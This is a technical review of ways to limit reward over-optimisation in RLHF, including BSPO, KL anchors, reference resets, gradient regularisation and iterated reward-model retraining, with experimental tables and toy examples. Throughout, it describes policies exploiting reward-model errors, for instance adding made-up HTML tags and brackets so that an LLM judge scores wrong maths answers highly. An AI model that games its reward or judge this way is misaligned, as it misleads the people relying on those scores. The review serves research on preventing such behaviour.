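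The most relevant comparison for choosing an anchor is a plot of gold reward against KL divergence from the initial model, for BSPO and for KL penalties of several strengths. BSPO kept improving at distances beyond those where the KL-penalised policies began to over-optimise. Gao and colleagues had found that a stronger penalty only made a run settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. BSPO reached gold rewards that no penalty strength achieved, so it must have moved the policy in a better direction, not just stopped it at a better point.

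Dai and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's errors on unsupported responses. The accuracy gap described earlier, 75.91% on supported pairs against 58.10% on unsupported ones, comes from one of three PPO runs. The other two also showed a gap, with 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%.

The unsupported tokens may not have caused all of it. Unsupported responses become more common as training goes on, but by then the policy has also been optimised for longer against the reward model's errors. Even a response made entirely of supported tokens would be more likely to exploit those errors late in training. Length may also matter, because a longer response has more chances to include an unsupported token. If one token in 500 fell below the threshold by chance, 18% of 100-token responses would count as unsupported, but 55% of 400-token responses would. PPO's responses grew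 almost to the maximum length in these experiments. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of the same length, from the same stage of training, would better isolate the effect of the tokens.

The same caution applies to the counts of unsupported tokens. With the other methods, the average number of such tokens per response rose sharply as over-optimisation set in, while under BSPO it stayed low. This shows that the rule worked as intended, even though it acts indirectly through the advantages, but not that unsupported tokens caused the gold reward to fall.

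BSPO's responses were shorter than those from PPO and longer than those from KL-penalised PPO. This is encouraging, but as with any support constraint, the policy could still learn a length bias present in the reward data.

### Tests with noisy labels and other judges

Dai and colleagues also tried an evaluation closer to human judgement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback's original labels, used it to train policies by three methods, and had GPT-4o compare the results. They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which put them on a single scale. The initial model's rating was 1178.

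| Method | Elo after 79 steps | Elo after 158 steps | Wins against the initial model after 79 steps | Wins after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 1202 | 1195 | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Most of the published win rates are consistent with a test set of 252 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about 3 percentage points. BSPO's gain over the initial model would then be well outside sampling error, but PPO's decline, which Dai and colleagues call severe, would not. In a direct comparison at 158 steps, BSPO beat the ensemble 57% of the time, about two standard errors above 50%.

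Neither this test nor a further gold-reward test on AlpacaFarm, another instruction-following dataset, included a KL-penalised policy. On AlpacaFarm, PPO and the ensemble over-optimised while BSPO kept improving. Both tests support BSPO as a remedy for over-optimisation, but they don't show whether it beats a KL penalty.

BSPO also did well against methods that learn directly from comparisons. DPO beat the initial model 66% of the time but beat BSPO only 26% of the time. Regularized Preference Optimization, which adds a supervised loss to DPO, beat them 71% and 30% of the time, respectively. Dai and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to reinforcement learning, which lets a policy discover responses not in the dataset.

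With random errors in 15% of the labels used to train the 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, every method reached a lower gold reward, but BSPO still did best and did not over-optimise. Probability thresholds for supported tokens from one in 10,000 to one in a million all worked. A threshold of one in 1,000 slowed the improvement, perhaps by excluding acceptable tokens, and so did one in 10 million, perhaps by admitting bad ones. Varying the value given to unsupported tokens between −10, the lowest possible reward in that setting, and −25 made little difference.

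So a developer has some room for error in choosing the threshold, at least with this dataset. But the random label errors cover only one weakness of real labels. Dai and colleagues note that people are less consistent than a gold model, and that BSPO assumes a well-trained reward model. If the labels share a bias, BSPO will optimize for it as far as the supported tokens allow.

### Which change made the difference?

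BSPO uses π_D instead of π_0, and it replaces a penalty that grows with the log-ratio by a rule that does not affect supported tokens. Dai and colleagues ran two of the four possible combinations of distribution and penalty or rule.

| Anchor | KL penalty | Support constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, π_0 | Tested | Not tested |
| Reward data, π_D | Not tested | Tested (BSPO) |

The form of the limit could by itself explain much of the result. Suppose π_0 and π_D are identical, and both give a certain token a probability of 2%. If the policy raises this to 90%, the token's log-ratio is log 45, or about 3.8. Raising another token from one in 100,000 to one in 2,222 gives the same log-ratio, so the KL penalty for writing either token is the same. BSPO acts against only the second token, even though the anchor is the same distribution.

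The two anchors may also exclude mostly the same tokens. Both π_0 and the fitted π_D are pretrained language models further trained on responses to instructions, so a garbled word or a sudden change of topic probably has a probability below the threshold under either. If over-optimised responses mostly contain such tokens, a support constraint built on π_0 would prevent them about as well as one built on π_D, without needing the reward data.

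The anchors would differ on tokens that only one of them supports. UltraFeedback contains responses from many models, so it probably supports phrasings and formats that Alpaca-7B rarely uses. Restricting the policy to π_0's support would forbid these, while restricting it to π_D's would allow them. That would be an advantage of π_D, but Dai and colleagues don't report how often such tokens occur or whether the policy gained from them.

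Neither missing experiment would be difficult to run. For a KL penalty toward π_D, developers could replace the initial model's next-token probabilities with ScoreLM's in the ordinary penalty. For a support constraint on π_0, they could compare the initial model's probability of each token with the same threshold. If BSPO clearly beat the support constraint on π_0, its advantage would be due to the choice of anchor.

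BSPO also acts on the critic's values, while the KL penalty acts on the reward. This difference should matter less in principle. If developers instead subtracted a large fixed amount from the reward for each unsupported token, the best policy would still be the one with the highest learned reward among those that use only supported tokens. Training could differ, though, because the direct penalty would not be multiplied by 1 − κ.

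### An independent test with matching anchors

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared BSPO with other methods in a pipeline where the initial model wrote all the reward data. The behaviour policy and the initial model are therefore the same distribution, apart from errors in fitting π_D. Any large difference between BSPO and a KL penalty in this setting must come from something other than the anchor.

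They found no public code for BSPO, so they wrote their own version from the paper. They trained policies from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families either to summarise Reddit posts or to follow AlpacaFarm instructions. The table gives the percentage of the trained policies' responses that the gold model ranked above a reference response. The KL-penalised method is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. AdvPO, from 2024, uses the reward model's training data to estimate how uncertain each score is. SignCert-PO is the new method proposed by Ono and colleagues.

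| Task and policy | Initial model | KL penalty | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
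| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

With the two smaller summarisation models, BSPO beat the KL penalty by 19 and 11 points. These are the most reliable comparisons, because Ono and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds and tried six penalty strengths and three BSPO thresholds. Both methods refer to the same distribution here, so BSPO's advantage can't be due to a better anchor. It fits the view that a support constraint sometimes limits the policy better than a KL penalty does, although the underlying training algorithms may also have differed.

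With the two larger summarisation models, BSPO lost to the KL penalty by 14 and 27 points. One possible reason is that larger reward models are more accurate, so the KL-penalised policy had fewer errors to exploit and BSPO's restriction did more harm than good. But Ono and colleagues also changed the gold model for the larger policies, did not tune the KL penalty for them, and ran BSPO only once. Tuning the KL penalty could only have widened the gap.

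On the instruction task, BSPO and the KL penalty both left the policy worse than the initial model. BSPO's small lead is within the variation between the KL-penalised runs. By contrast, Dai and colleagues reported steady improvement on AlpacaFarm, but they used a larger policy, different reward data and a different gold model.

The final scores also understate how well the KL penalty would do if a developer could stop training at the right time. On the smallest summarisation model, the KL-penalised policy peaked at 55.8% during training, well above BSPO's final 40.4%, before falling to 21.0%. DPO, which uses no separate reward model, finished at 49.2% on the same task but lost to BSPO by a wide margin in the experiments of Dai and colleagues. How these methods rank evidently depends on the models and data.

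Ono and colleagues have an interest in their own method doing well, and a reimplementation may miss details that made the original work. Some of those details, such as κ, are not in the published settings. They checked the ranking with a second judge, Gemma-3-27B, which is unrelated to the other models in the comparison. On the smallest summarisation model, it preferred BSPO's summaries to the references 21.9% of the time and the KL-penalised policy's 13.3% of the time. These rates were lower than with the first judge, but the methods ranked in the same order.

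The two groups also differ on how much computation BSPO adds. Dai and colleagues call the extra computation negligible compared with PPO. In the tests by Ono and colleagues, each BSPO step took 32% longer than a Dr. GRPO step with Pythia 1B and 25% longer with Qwen2.5 1.5B. At least part of this difference comes from the baselines, since PPO already trains a critic and Dr. GRPO does not.

### Judging each score instead of each token

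SignCert-PO beat BSPO in five of the six settings without using the reward data at all. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage, A, is its score minus the group's average. Ono and colleagues calculate how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move before A changed sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the list of numbers by which the reward model represents the response internally, and h̄ is the group's average. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is.

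Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 2, but one is at a distance of 4 from the group's average representation and the other at 20. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1, so with ε = 0.2 their multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training therefore makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, although the reward model scored them equally.

This method targets unreliable scores, but it still needed a KL penalty to limit the policy's total distance from the initial model. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty strength to 0.001 on the smallest summarisation model, the gold reward collapsed both with and without the new weights. At 0.005 and 0.01, the weights improved the result. BSPO may benefit in the same way from the KL term in its published algorithm.

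*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also reports better results than a KL penalty. Its method changes how the reward model is trained and limits the distribution of responses as a whole. The paper attributes the advantage over the KL penalty to the greater freedom this kind of limit leaves the policy. As with BSPO, this claim concerns the form of the limit more than the anchor.

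*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a different test of familiarity for best-of-n sampling. It trains a small network to reproduce a fixed network's output on typical responses, then treats a large error on a new response as a sign that the response is unusual. The test is meant to detect responses unlike the reward model's training data, but the small network is trained on responses sampled from the policy, as a convenient substitute. If other models wrote the reward data, the test measures familiarity with the wrong distribution and could accept responses unlike any the reward model was trained on.

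Even a correct measure of familiarity may not identify the unreliable scores. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared DPO policies trained with penalties of different strengths. Stronger penalties brought the policy's responses closer to the average of the reward model's training examples, but the scores for those responses varied more across an ensemble of reward models. The proposed explanation is that the strongly penalised policies produced a narrow range of responses on which the ensemble's scores happened to differ. Distance from an average is a crude measure, since a response can be close to the average of the data and far from every example in it. Still, the result suggests that closeness to the reward data doesn't guarantee an accurate score.

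BSPO has the most trouble with unfamiliar prompts, a limit that Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The language-model half of ScoreLM will probably still assign any fluent answer enough probability to count as supported. For example, if the reward data contain no medical questions, a confident but wrong diagnosis in ordinary English could pass the test at every token. To catch this, a developer would have to check whether the prompt resembles the reward data before relying on the score of a response.

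## What happens when the anchor moves with the policy?

Some training recipes let the anchor follow the policy, either by periodically replacing it with the current policy (a reference reset) or by averaging the two. In theory, this only weakens the limit on how far the policy can move. In one set of summarisation experiments, however, it gave clearly better results than a fixed penalty for three of four models, even though a moving anchor drifts away from both the initial model and the reward model's training data.

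### Limits on each step

PPO already limits movement from a recent copy of the policy. It generates a batch of responses with the sampling policy, π_old, and makes several updates on that batch. For each token it computes w, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, and it maximises the average of

min{ w · A, clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A }.

Here A is the token's advantage, and the clip function replaces any w outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c with the nearer endpoint. Suppose c is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10% when the policy sampled it. Raising that probability to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further does not, so above 12% the token stops contributing to the updates.

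The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the clipping limit is then measured from 12%. At this rate, a token's probability could rise from 10% to nearly 1 in 13 batches, and from one in a million to nearly 1 in about 76. Clipping also doesn't pull a token back once it has passed the limit. A KL penalty toward the initial model, π_0, depends on the total change. With λ = 0.1, if a token's probability has risen from one in a million to nearly 1, the penalty subtracts about 1.4 points of reward every time the policy generates that token, however many batches the change took.

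The term "trust region" can obscure the difference between a fixed anchor and a moving one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it for the KL penalty toward a fixed reference, while *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an anchor that moves.

### Resets and moving averages

ProRL, a recipe for long runs on tasks with checkable answers, uses reference resets to keep training going. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, such runs stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty outweighs the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports the same problem. Its remedy is to copy a recent version of the policy into the anchor and restart the optimiser, which clears the running averages used to scale its updates. The penalty still applies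 between resets because it helps preserve variety and stabilises training.

Gorbatovski and colleagues had a different reason for moving the anchor. They worked with DPO. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, its loss is −log σ(m), where

m = λ · [ log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) ]

and π_ref is the anchor. DPO often makes both responses less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then has to go to other responses, including ones that appear nowhere in the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that training has trouble reversing this because the loss flattens as m grows. At m = 4, the factor that sets a pair's pull on the policy is 0.018. A reset makes π_ref equal to π, which returns m to zero and this factor to 0.5.

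Trust Region DPO, a method from Gorbatovski and colleagues, has two versions. The hard version copies the policy into the anchor every τ steps. The soft version updates the anchor's weights after every step, setting them to α times the policy's weights plus (1 − α) times the anchor's old weights. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO moved probability onto sequences outside the data, and both versions reduced this. On Reddit summaries, with models of 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge, they report that moving the anchor improved the win rate by 8.4% for DPO and by 14.3% and 15% for two related methods. With a smaller model, the moving anchor also gave better-rated answers at the same KL divergence from the initial model.

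For that smaller model, the soft version worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6, which makes the anchor's weights no more than one update old on average. The anchor then nearly matches the policy, which keeps m close to zero throughout training. The hard version worked well with τ = 512, which lets m grow for 512 steps before the anchor is replaced. The two versions may therefore help for different reasons, which makes the mechanism harder to identify.

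*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the anchor in reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. If the weights move by the same amount at every step, the average trails them by (1 − α)/α steps, or 99 steps at α = 0.01. This gap does not grow as the policy travels further, so the penalty depends on how fast the policy is moving. The paper reports significant improvements over standard GRPO, but they can't be attributed to the anchor alone because the method also changes how the KL divergence of each token is estimated.

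The anchor can also move without an explicit KL penalty. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, describe the method behind the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, which minimises the average of

[ λ log( π(y)/π_old(y) ) − ( r(y) − r̄ ) ]²,

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. The policy's log-ratio to its recent copy has to match how much better than average a response is, so a large λ permits only small changes. Wang (2025), in *APO*, likewise resets the anchor to the sampling policy at every iteration, for mathematics problems with checked answers. The five methods in that comparison performed about equally well, and it included no version of APO with a fixed anchor.

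### Why resets should only weaken the penalty

If each stretch of training between resets reached its exact optimum, resets would do nothing that a smaller λ could not. Call each stretch a round. The first round is anchored to π_0, so its best policy is

π_1(y) ∝ π_0(y) · e^(r(y)/λ).

The second round is anchored to π_1, which gives

π_2(y) ∝ π_1(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) ∝ π_0(y) · e^(2r(y)/λ).

Each further round multiplies by the same factor, so after k rounds

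π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) · e^(k·r(y)/λ) = π_0(y) · e^(r(y)/(λ/k)).

This is the solution for a single penalty toward π_0 with strength λ/k, so four rounds at λ = 2 are equivalent to one at λ = 0.5.

In the earlier example with four responses, the initial model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 70%, 28%, 1% and 1%, and the reward model gives its highest score to D, the worst response. The table shows the consequence over four rounds at λ = 2.

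| Round | Equivalent λ toward π_0 | KL from this round's anchor (nats) | KL from π_0 (nats) | Share of D | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.8% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 24.7% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 2.44 | 58.6% | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3.69 | 81.4% | −1.24 |

Each round moves the policy at most 0.32 nats from its anchor, but the policy ends 3.69 nats from the initial model. With enough rounds, it would always write D. The only remaining limit is that the policy can't produce outputs that have zero probability under π_0, and for a language model almost no outputs do.

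### Where experiments depart from the formula

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on Reddit summaries. They sampled about 278,000 pairs of summaries from the initial model, so the initial model and the behaviour policy are the same distribution. They labelled the pairs with a gold model of 8 billion parameters and trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained policies with GRPO, using either a fixed KL penalty toward π_0 or a stronger penalty whose anchor they reset every 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

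| Policy | Initial model | DPO | Trust Region DPO | GRPO, fixed KL penalty | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets added about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 points for Pythia 2.8B, but made no real difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B. With resets, Pythia 1B beat Pythia 2.8B trained with a fixed penalty. The gains were smallest where the fixed penalty already worked best. One possible explanation is that better reward models leave fewer errors for resets to prevent, but four models are too few to establish this.

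Ackermann and colleagues tried six strengths of the fixed penalty, from 0.03 to 0.08, for Pythia 1B. At any given KL divergence from π_0, resets reached a higher gold reward than all six, which is evidence against the objection that the fixed penalty was simply too strong. They also compared a fixed-penalty run at λ = 0.06 with a reset run at λ = 0.3, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. Around that point, the learned rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

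They then kept the anchor at π_0 and lowered λ in stages, using λ/k in stage k, so that each stage had the same optimum as the matching round of resets. This did better than a constant λ but worse than resets. Since the two procedures share an optimum in theory, at least one of them must have ended somewhere else. The λ/k formula describes where training would end if it fully converged, but where a real run ends also depends on the path it takes.

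Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence from π_0 determined the gold reward whatever the value of λ. Given these results, that finding may hold for different strengths of one fixed penalty but not for a moving anchor. π_0 and π_D coincide in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, so the results also show that two policies can be equally far from the reward data and still differ greatly in how badly they exploit the reward model.

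### Sharp and flat peaks in the learned reward

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the learned reward around the final policy. At a sharp peak, a small change in the policy's weights lowers the learned reward a lot, while at a flat one it makes little difference. They argue that sharp peaks are more likely to be errors. Two nearly identical responses should have similar true rewards, so when the reward model scores them far apart, it is probably wrong about at least one.

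Suppose the true reward can change by at most L per unit of distance between responses. Let P be the chance that two responses from the policy are within a distance δ of each other but have learned rewards more than K apart, where K is larger than Lδ. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's average loss on the policy's responses exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P.

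If K is 3 and Lδ is 0.5, this comes to 0.22 · P. If a tenth of pairs behave this way, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

Resets matter here because each round continues after the reward stops rising. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient became large at the start of each round while the learned reward climbed quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the peak became flatter, and the reward model's loss on the policy's own summaries fell, measured with the gold model's labels. The next round therefore began where the reward model was more accurate. Longer rounds gave a better gold reward for the same KL divergence, but 400 steps per round took too much computation for regular use.

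The account has gaps that Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. The proof assumes a policy that chooses points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens, and there is no agreed measure of distance between responses. The bound also shows only that a sharp peak implies an error, and a flat region can be wrong too. A reward model that adds a little reward for every extra sentence has no sharp peak, so flatness would be poor protection against the length bias that Singhal and colleagues found. The gradient, the sharpness and the loss all fell together late in each round, so the run shows that they are related but not which causes which.

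The account offers an explanation for the weak results of Trust Region DPO in the table, where it beat ordinary DPO by at most 2 points and lost to it with both Pythia models. DPO has no reward model, so it has no sharp peaks of this kind to avoid. Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation does not apply to GRPO, because GRPO, according to Ackermann and colleagues, does not make preferred and rejected responses less probable together. The same change of anchor may therefore work differently in DPO and GRPO. But the gap between the two groups' DPO results remains puzzling, since both tested Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, though with different judges.

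### Removing the anchor altogether

If flatness is what helps, a developer could aim for it directly. Ackermann and colleagues did this with a method they call gradient regularisation, which needs no anchor. They dropped the KL penalty and instead subtracted from the learned reward a multiple of the gradient's squared length. To estimate the effect of this term, the training program computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two.

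They compared it with resets on AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons for the reward model and judged the trained policies. The table gives percentage win rates against reference answers for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
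| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Resets and the fixed penalty perform similarly here, though the fixed penalty is ahead for the largest model. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5B pipeline twice, starting from the initial fine-tuning. Resets scored 22.3% against the fixed penalty's 25.1% in one repetition, and 42.4% against 38.5% in the other. The fixed penalty's results ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the three pipelines, so differences of a few points between methods are hard to interpret.

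Two features of this experiment may have reduced the benefit of resets. Training lasted 500 or 1,000 steps, which allows only a few rounds of 200 steps. The team also stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, and early stopping limits the harm from over-optimisation under any anchor.

Gradient regularisation came first for all three sizes in the table, but it did less well on summaries. In a single-seed ablation with Pythia 1B, its best setting reached 58.4%, below both the fixed penalty and resets. Gradient regularisation may still be better at keeping the reward model accurate. With a strong setting on the summarisation task, the reward model's loss on the policy's responses fell below its value at the start of training, which Ackermann and colleagues did not see with either kind of KL penalty.

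They also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two sources of reward. In one, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded the response against the correct answer. Both included bonuses for following a format. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
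|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and had almost no effect on the larger one. With the judge, the larger model reached 55.5% with the penalty and failed almost completely without it. Without regularisation, policies learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to give wrong answers high scores. The smaller model's gain from the penalty with the judge was within the variation between seeds.

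This fits the view that the penalty is most useful when the policy can exploit the reward. It is weaker evidence about the best penalty strength, because Ackermann and colleagues used λ = 0.05 throughout without tuning it for mathematics. The judge had no comparison data from this task, so the initial model was the natural anchor. The experiment included no resets.

### Coverage collapse under a fixed anchor

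Huang, Jiang and colleagues give another reason to move the anchor, based on how quickly training finds the best responses. They measure a policy's response coverage as

C_π = E_x[ 1 / π(best responses | x) ],

which is the average number of attempts the policy needs to write a best response. A low value is good. (This differs from the coverage coefficient used earlier, which compares a policy with the reward data.)

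One might expect training to make the best response steadily more common. But gradient methods learn most from what the policy already writes often. Suppose a policy writes the best response 10% of the time, a nearly-as-good one 70% and a bad one 20%, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is 0.73. If each response has its own adjustable score, the gradient for that score is the response's probability times its reward's distance from the average:

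best: 0.10 × 0.27 = 0.027; second: 0.70 × 0.17 = 0.119; bad: 0.20 × (−0.73) = −0.146.

The second response gains much more than the best one. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises to 0.76, but the probability of the best response falls from 10% to 9.7%.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct problems in which this decline goes much further. They study REINFORCE, the basic method on which PPO and GRPO build. For any ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with a single prompt and an initial model that needs at most six attempts, yet getting within ε of the highest possible reward, and staying there, takes

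T = Ω( C_t / (α√ε) ) steps, where C_t = exp( Θ(1/√ε) ).

Here α is the learning rate and C_t is the policy's response coverage at some point in training. Ω means "at least a constant times", and Θ means "equal up to constant factors". Cutting the target shortfall to a quarter roughly squares C_t. This is called coverage collapse. The average reward rises while the best response becomes exponentially rare, and training then stalls because the policy almost never produces the response it needs to learn from.

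The result holds for every λ, including zero, and for exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. A fixed KL penalty fails because λ has to be small, at most proportional to ε, for the policy to get close to the best reward, and a penalty that weak does little to prevent the collapse. At λ = 0.01, a response that has become a million times rarer than under π_0 gets a bonus of only 0.14 when the policy writes it.

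### How resets avoid the collapse

With resets, λ can stay large. In the example, an exactly solved round at λ = 1 multiplies the probabilities by e^1, e^0.9 and e^0, then rescales them to sum to 1. This raises the best response from 10% to 12.4%. The best response always gets the largest factor, so no exactly solved round can make it rarer.

The λ/k formula shows how fast the policy improves. Write J for the average reward and J* for its highest possible value, and let p be the probability of a best response under π_0. After k exact rounds, the policy π_k maximises J(π) − (λ/k) · KL(π ‖ π_0). One alternative is to write only best responses, in π_0's proportions, which earns J* at a divergence of log(1/p). The policy π_k must do at least as well, so

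J(π_k) ≥ J* − (λ/k) · log(1/p).

With p = 1/6 and λ = 1, the shortfall is below 0.01 after 180 rounds. A single penalty at λ/180 has the same optimum, but gradient training may take far longer to reach it.

Real rounds are never exact. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that nearly the same guarantee holds for T rounds if each one ends within

1 / ( 64 · C · T² · log(eT) )

nats of its exact solution, where C is the initial model's response coverage. For most prompts, the policy then never becomes less than half as likely as the initial model to write a best response. The condition is very strict. With C = 6, λ = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.01, the theorem calls for 249 rounds, each solved to within about six billionths of a nat. For a simplified model that learns only a linear function of frozen features, the total number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε³, which is far slower than the exponential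 growth under a fixed anchor.

This analysis uses clipping alongside the penalty. The penalty sets each round's target policy, and clipping limits how many samples the round needs. PPO reuses a batch from π_old and corrects for the policy's later changes by weighting each response by the ratio w, so a few very large ratios can dominate the estimate unless clipping caps their influence. Under the theory, clipping should be tighter when the penalty is stronger, because the target then stays closer to the anchor.

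The practical advice is to use a strong penalty and train each round nearly to completion, though Huang, Jiang and colleagues note that one to four gradient steps per round are common. Ackermann and colleagues arrived at similar settings by experiment, with rounds of 200 steps and penalties several times stronger than those they used with a fixed anchor. But coverage collapse does not explain their main result. If it did, resets would reach a high learned reward sooner, but they found a higher gold reward at a similar learned reward.

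The theory also assumes that the training reward is correct, because it defines the "best response" as the one that reward scores highest. This is reasonable when a program checks the answers, and in that case the theorem is a good argument for resets. With a learned reward, faster convergence can be harmful. In the four-response example, the reward model scores D highest, so resets would reliably bring the policy to D, which has a true reward of −2. A fixed anchor that slowed training would do less damage.

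## What changes when the reward model is retrained for the new policy?

Retraining the reward model on the current policy's outputs brings its training data closer to what the policy now produces, so the policy doesn't have to stay near the old data to get reliable scores. New labels can also correct errors that the policy has already exploited, which no anchor can do. In simulations, four rounds of retraining greatly reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. New labels are expensive, though, and reweighting old ones is cheaper but becomes unreliable once the policy has moved far from the old data.

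### One round of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. The policy from the previous round writes two responses to each prompt.
2. Annotators, or a gold reward model in simulations, mark the better one.
3. The developer keeps only the new comparisons or pools them with earlier ones.
4. A new reward model learns from this dataset, starting from the same pretrained network each time.
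5. The developer chooses a starting checkpoint for the policy, either the initial model or a later one.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the new reward model, and the next round begins.

If the developer keeps only the new comparisons, the behaviour policy π_D is the previous round's policy. Anchoring to the reward data then has the same effect as resetting the reference to it, except that the reward model has been trained on labels for that policy's outputs. If the developer pools the new comparisons with the old ones, π_D is a mixture of all the policies so far and changes more slowly. An anchor on the initial model, π_0, does not change in either case.

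In the earlier example with four responses, C is the best response, but the reward model scores D, the worst, at 4 instead of −2. After one round with a KL penalty toward π_0 at λ = 1, the policy writes D 25% of the time, so annotators see D often. The table gives the true reward after a second round at λ = 1, first if the new labels correct D's score and then if the annotators overrate D as the reward model does.

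| Anchor in the second round | D's score corrected to −2 | D still scored 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, π_0 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Pooled data from both rounds | 1.61 | −1.08 |
| New data only | 2.04 | −1.24 |

If the labels correct the error, moving the anchor lets the policy build on its progress toward C. Otherwise, it lets the policy build on its mistake, and a fixed anchor would limit the damage.

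### What to keep between rounds

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds on AlpacaFarm instructions, with 1,000 new comparisons per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. They used eight random seeds for nearly every configuration.

| Choice | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward data | Newest comparisons, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling did best, especially at 50 to 200 nats from π_0 |
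| Reward model | Newest model, or the mean, minimum or weight average of all models so far | Little difference for small reward models; the mean and minimum improved with larger ones |
| Starting policy | Initial model, last policy, or a blend of earlier weights | The initial model was the most reliable |

Policies trained in the first round collapsed to negative gold scores beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive at these distances with all three ways of choosing the data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

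Pooling gives the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of its advantage may come from the amount of data. The equal-sized sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, which suggests that the amount matters more than the mixture. But a developer who kept only the newest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than in the first round. A larger dataset can't explain that gain, so it is good evidence that labels on current outputs are more useful than labels on old ones. The experiments don't include a single round with 4,000 comparisons from the initial model, so they don't show how much a developer gains by spreading the same number of comparisons over several rounds.

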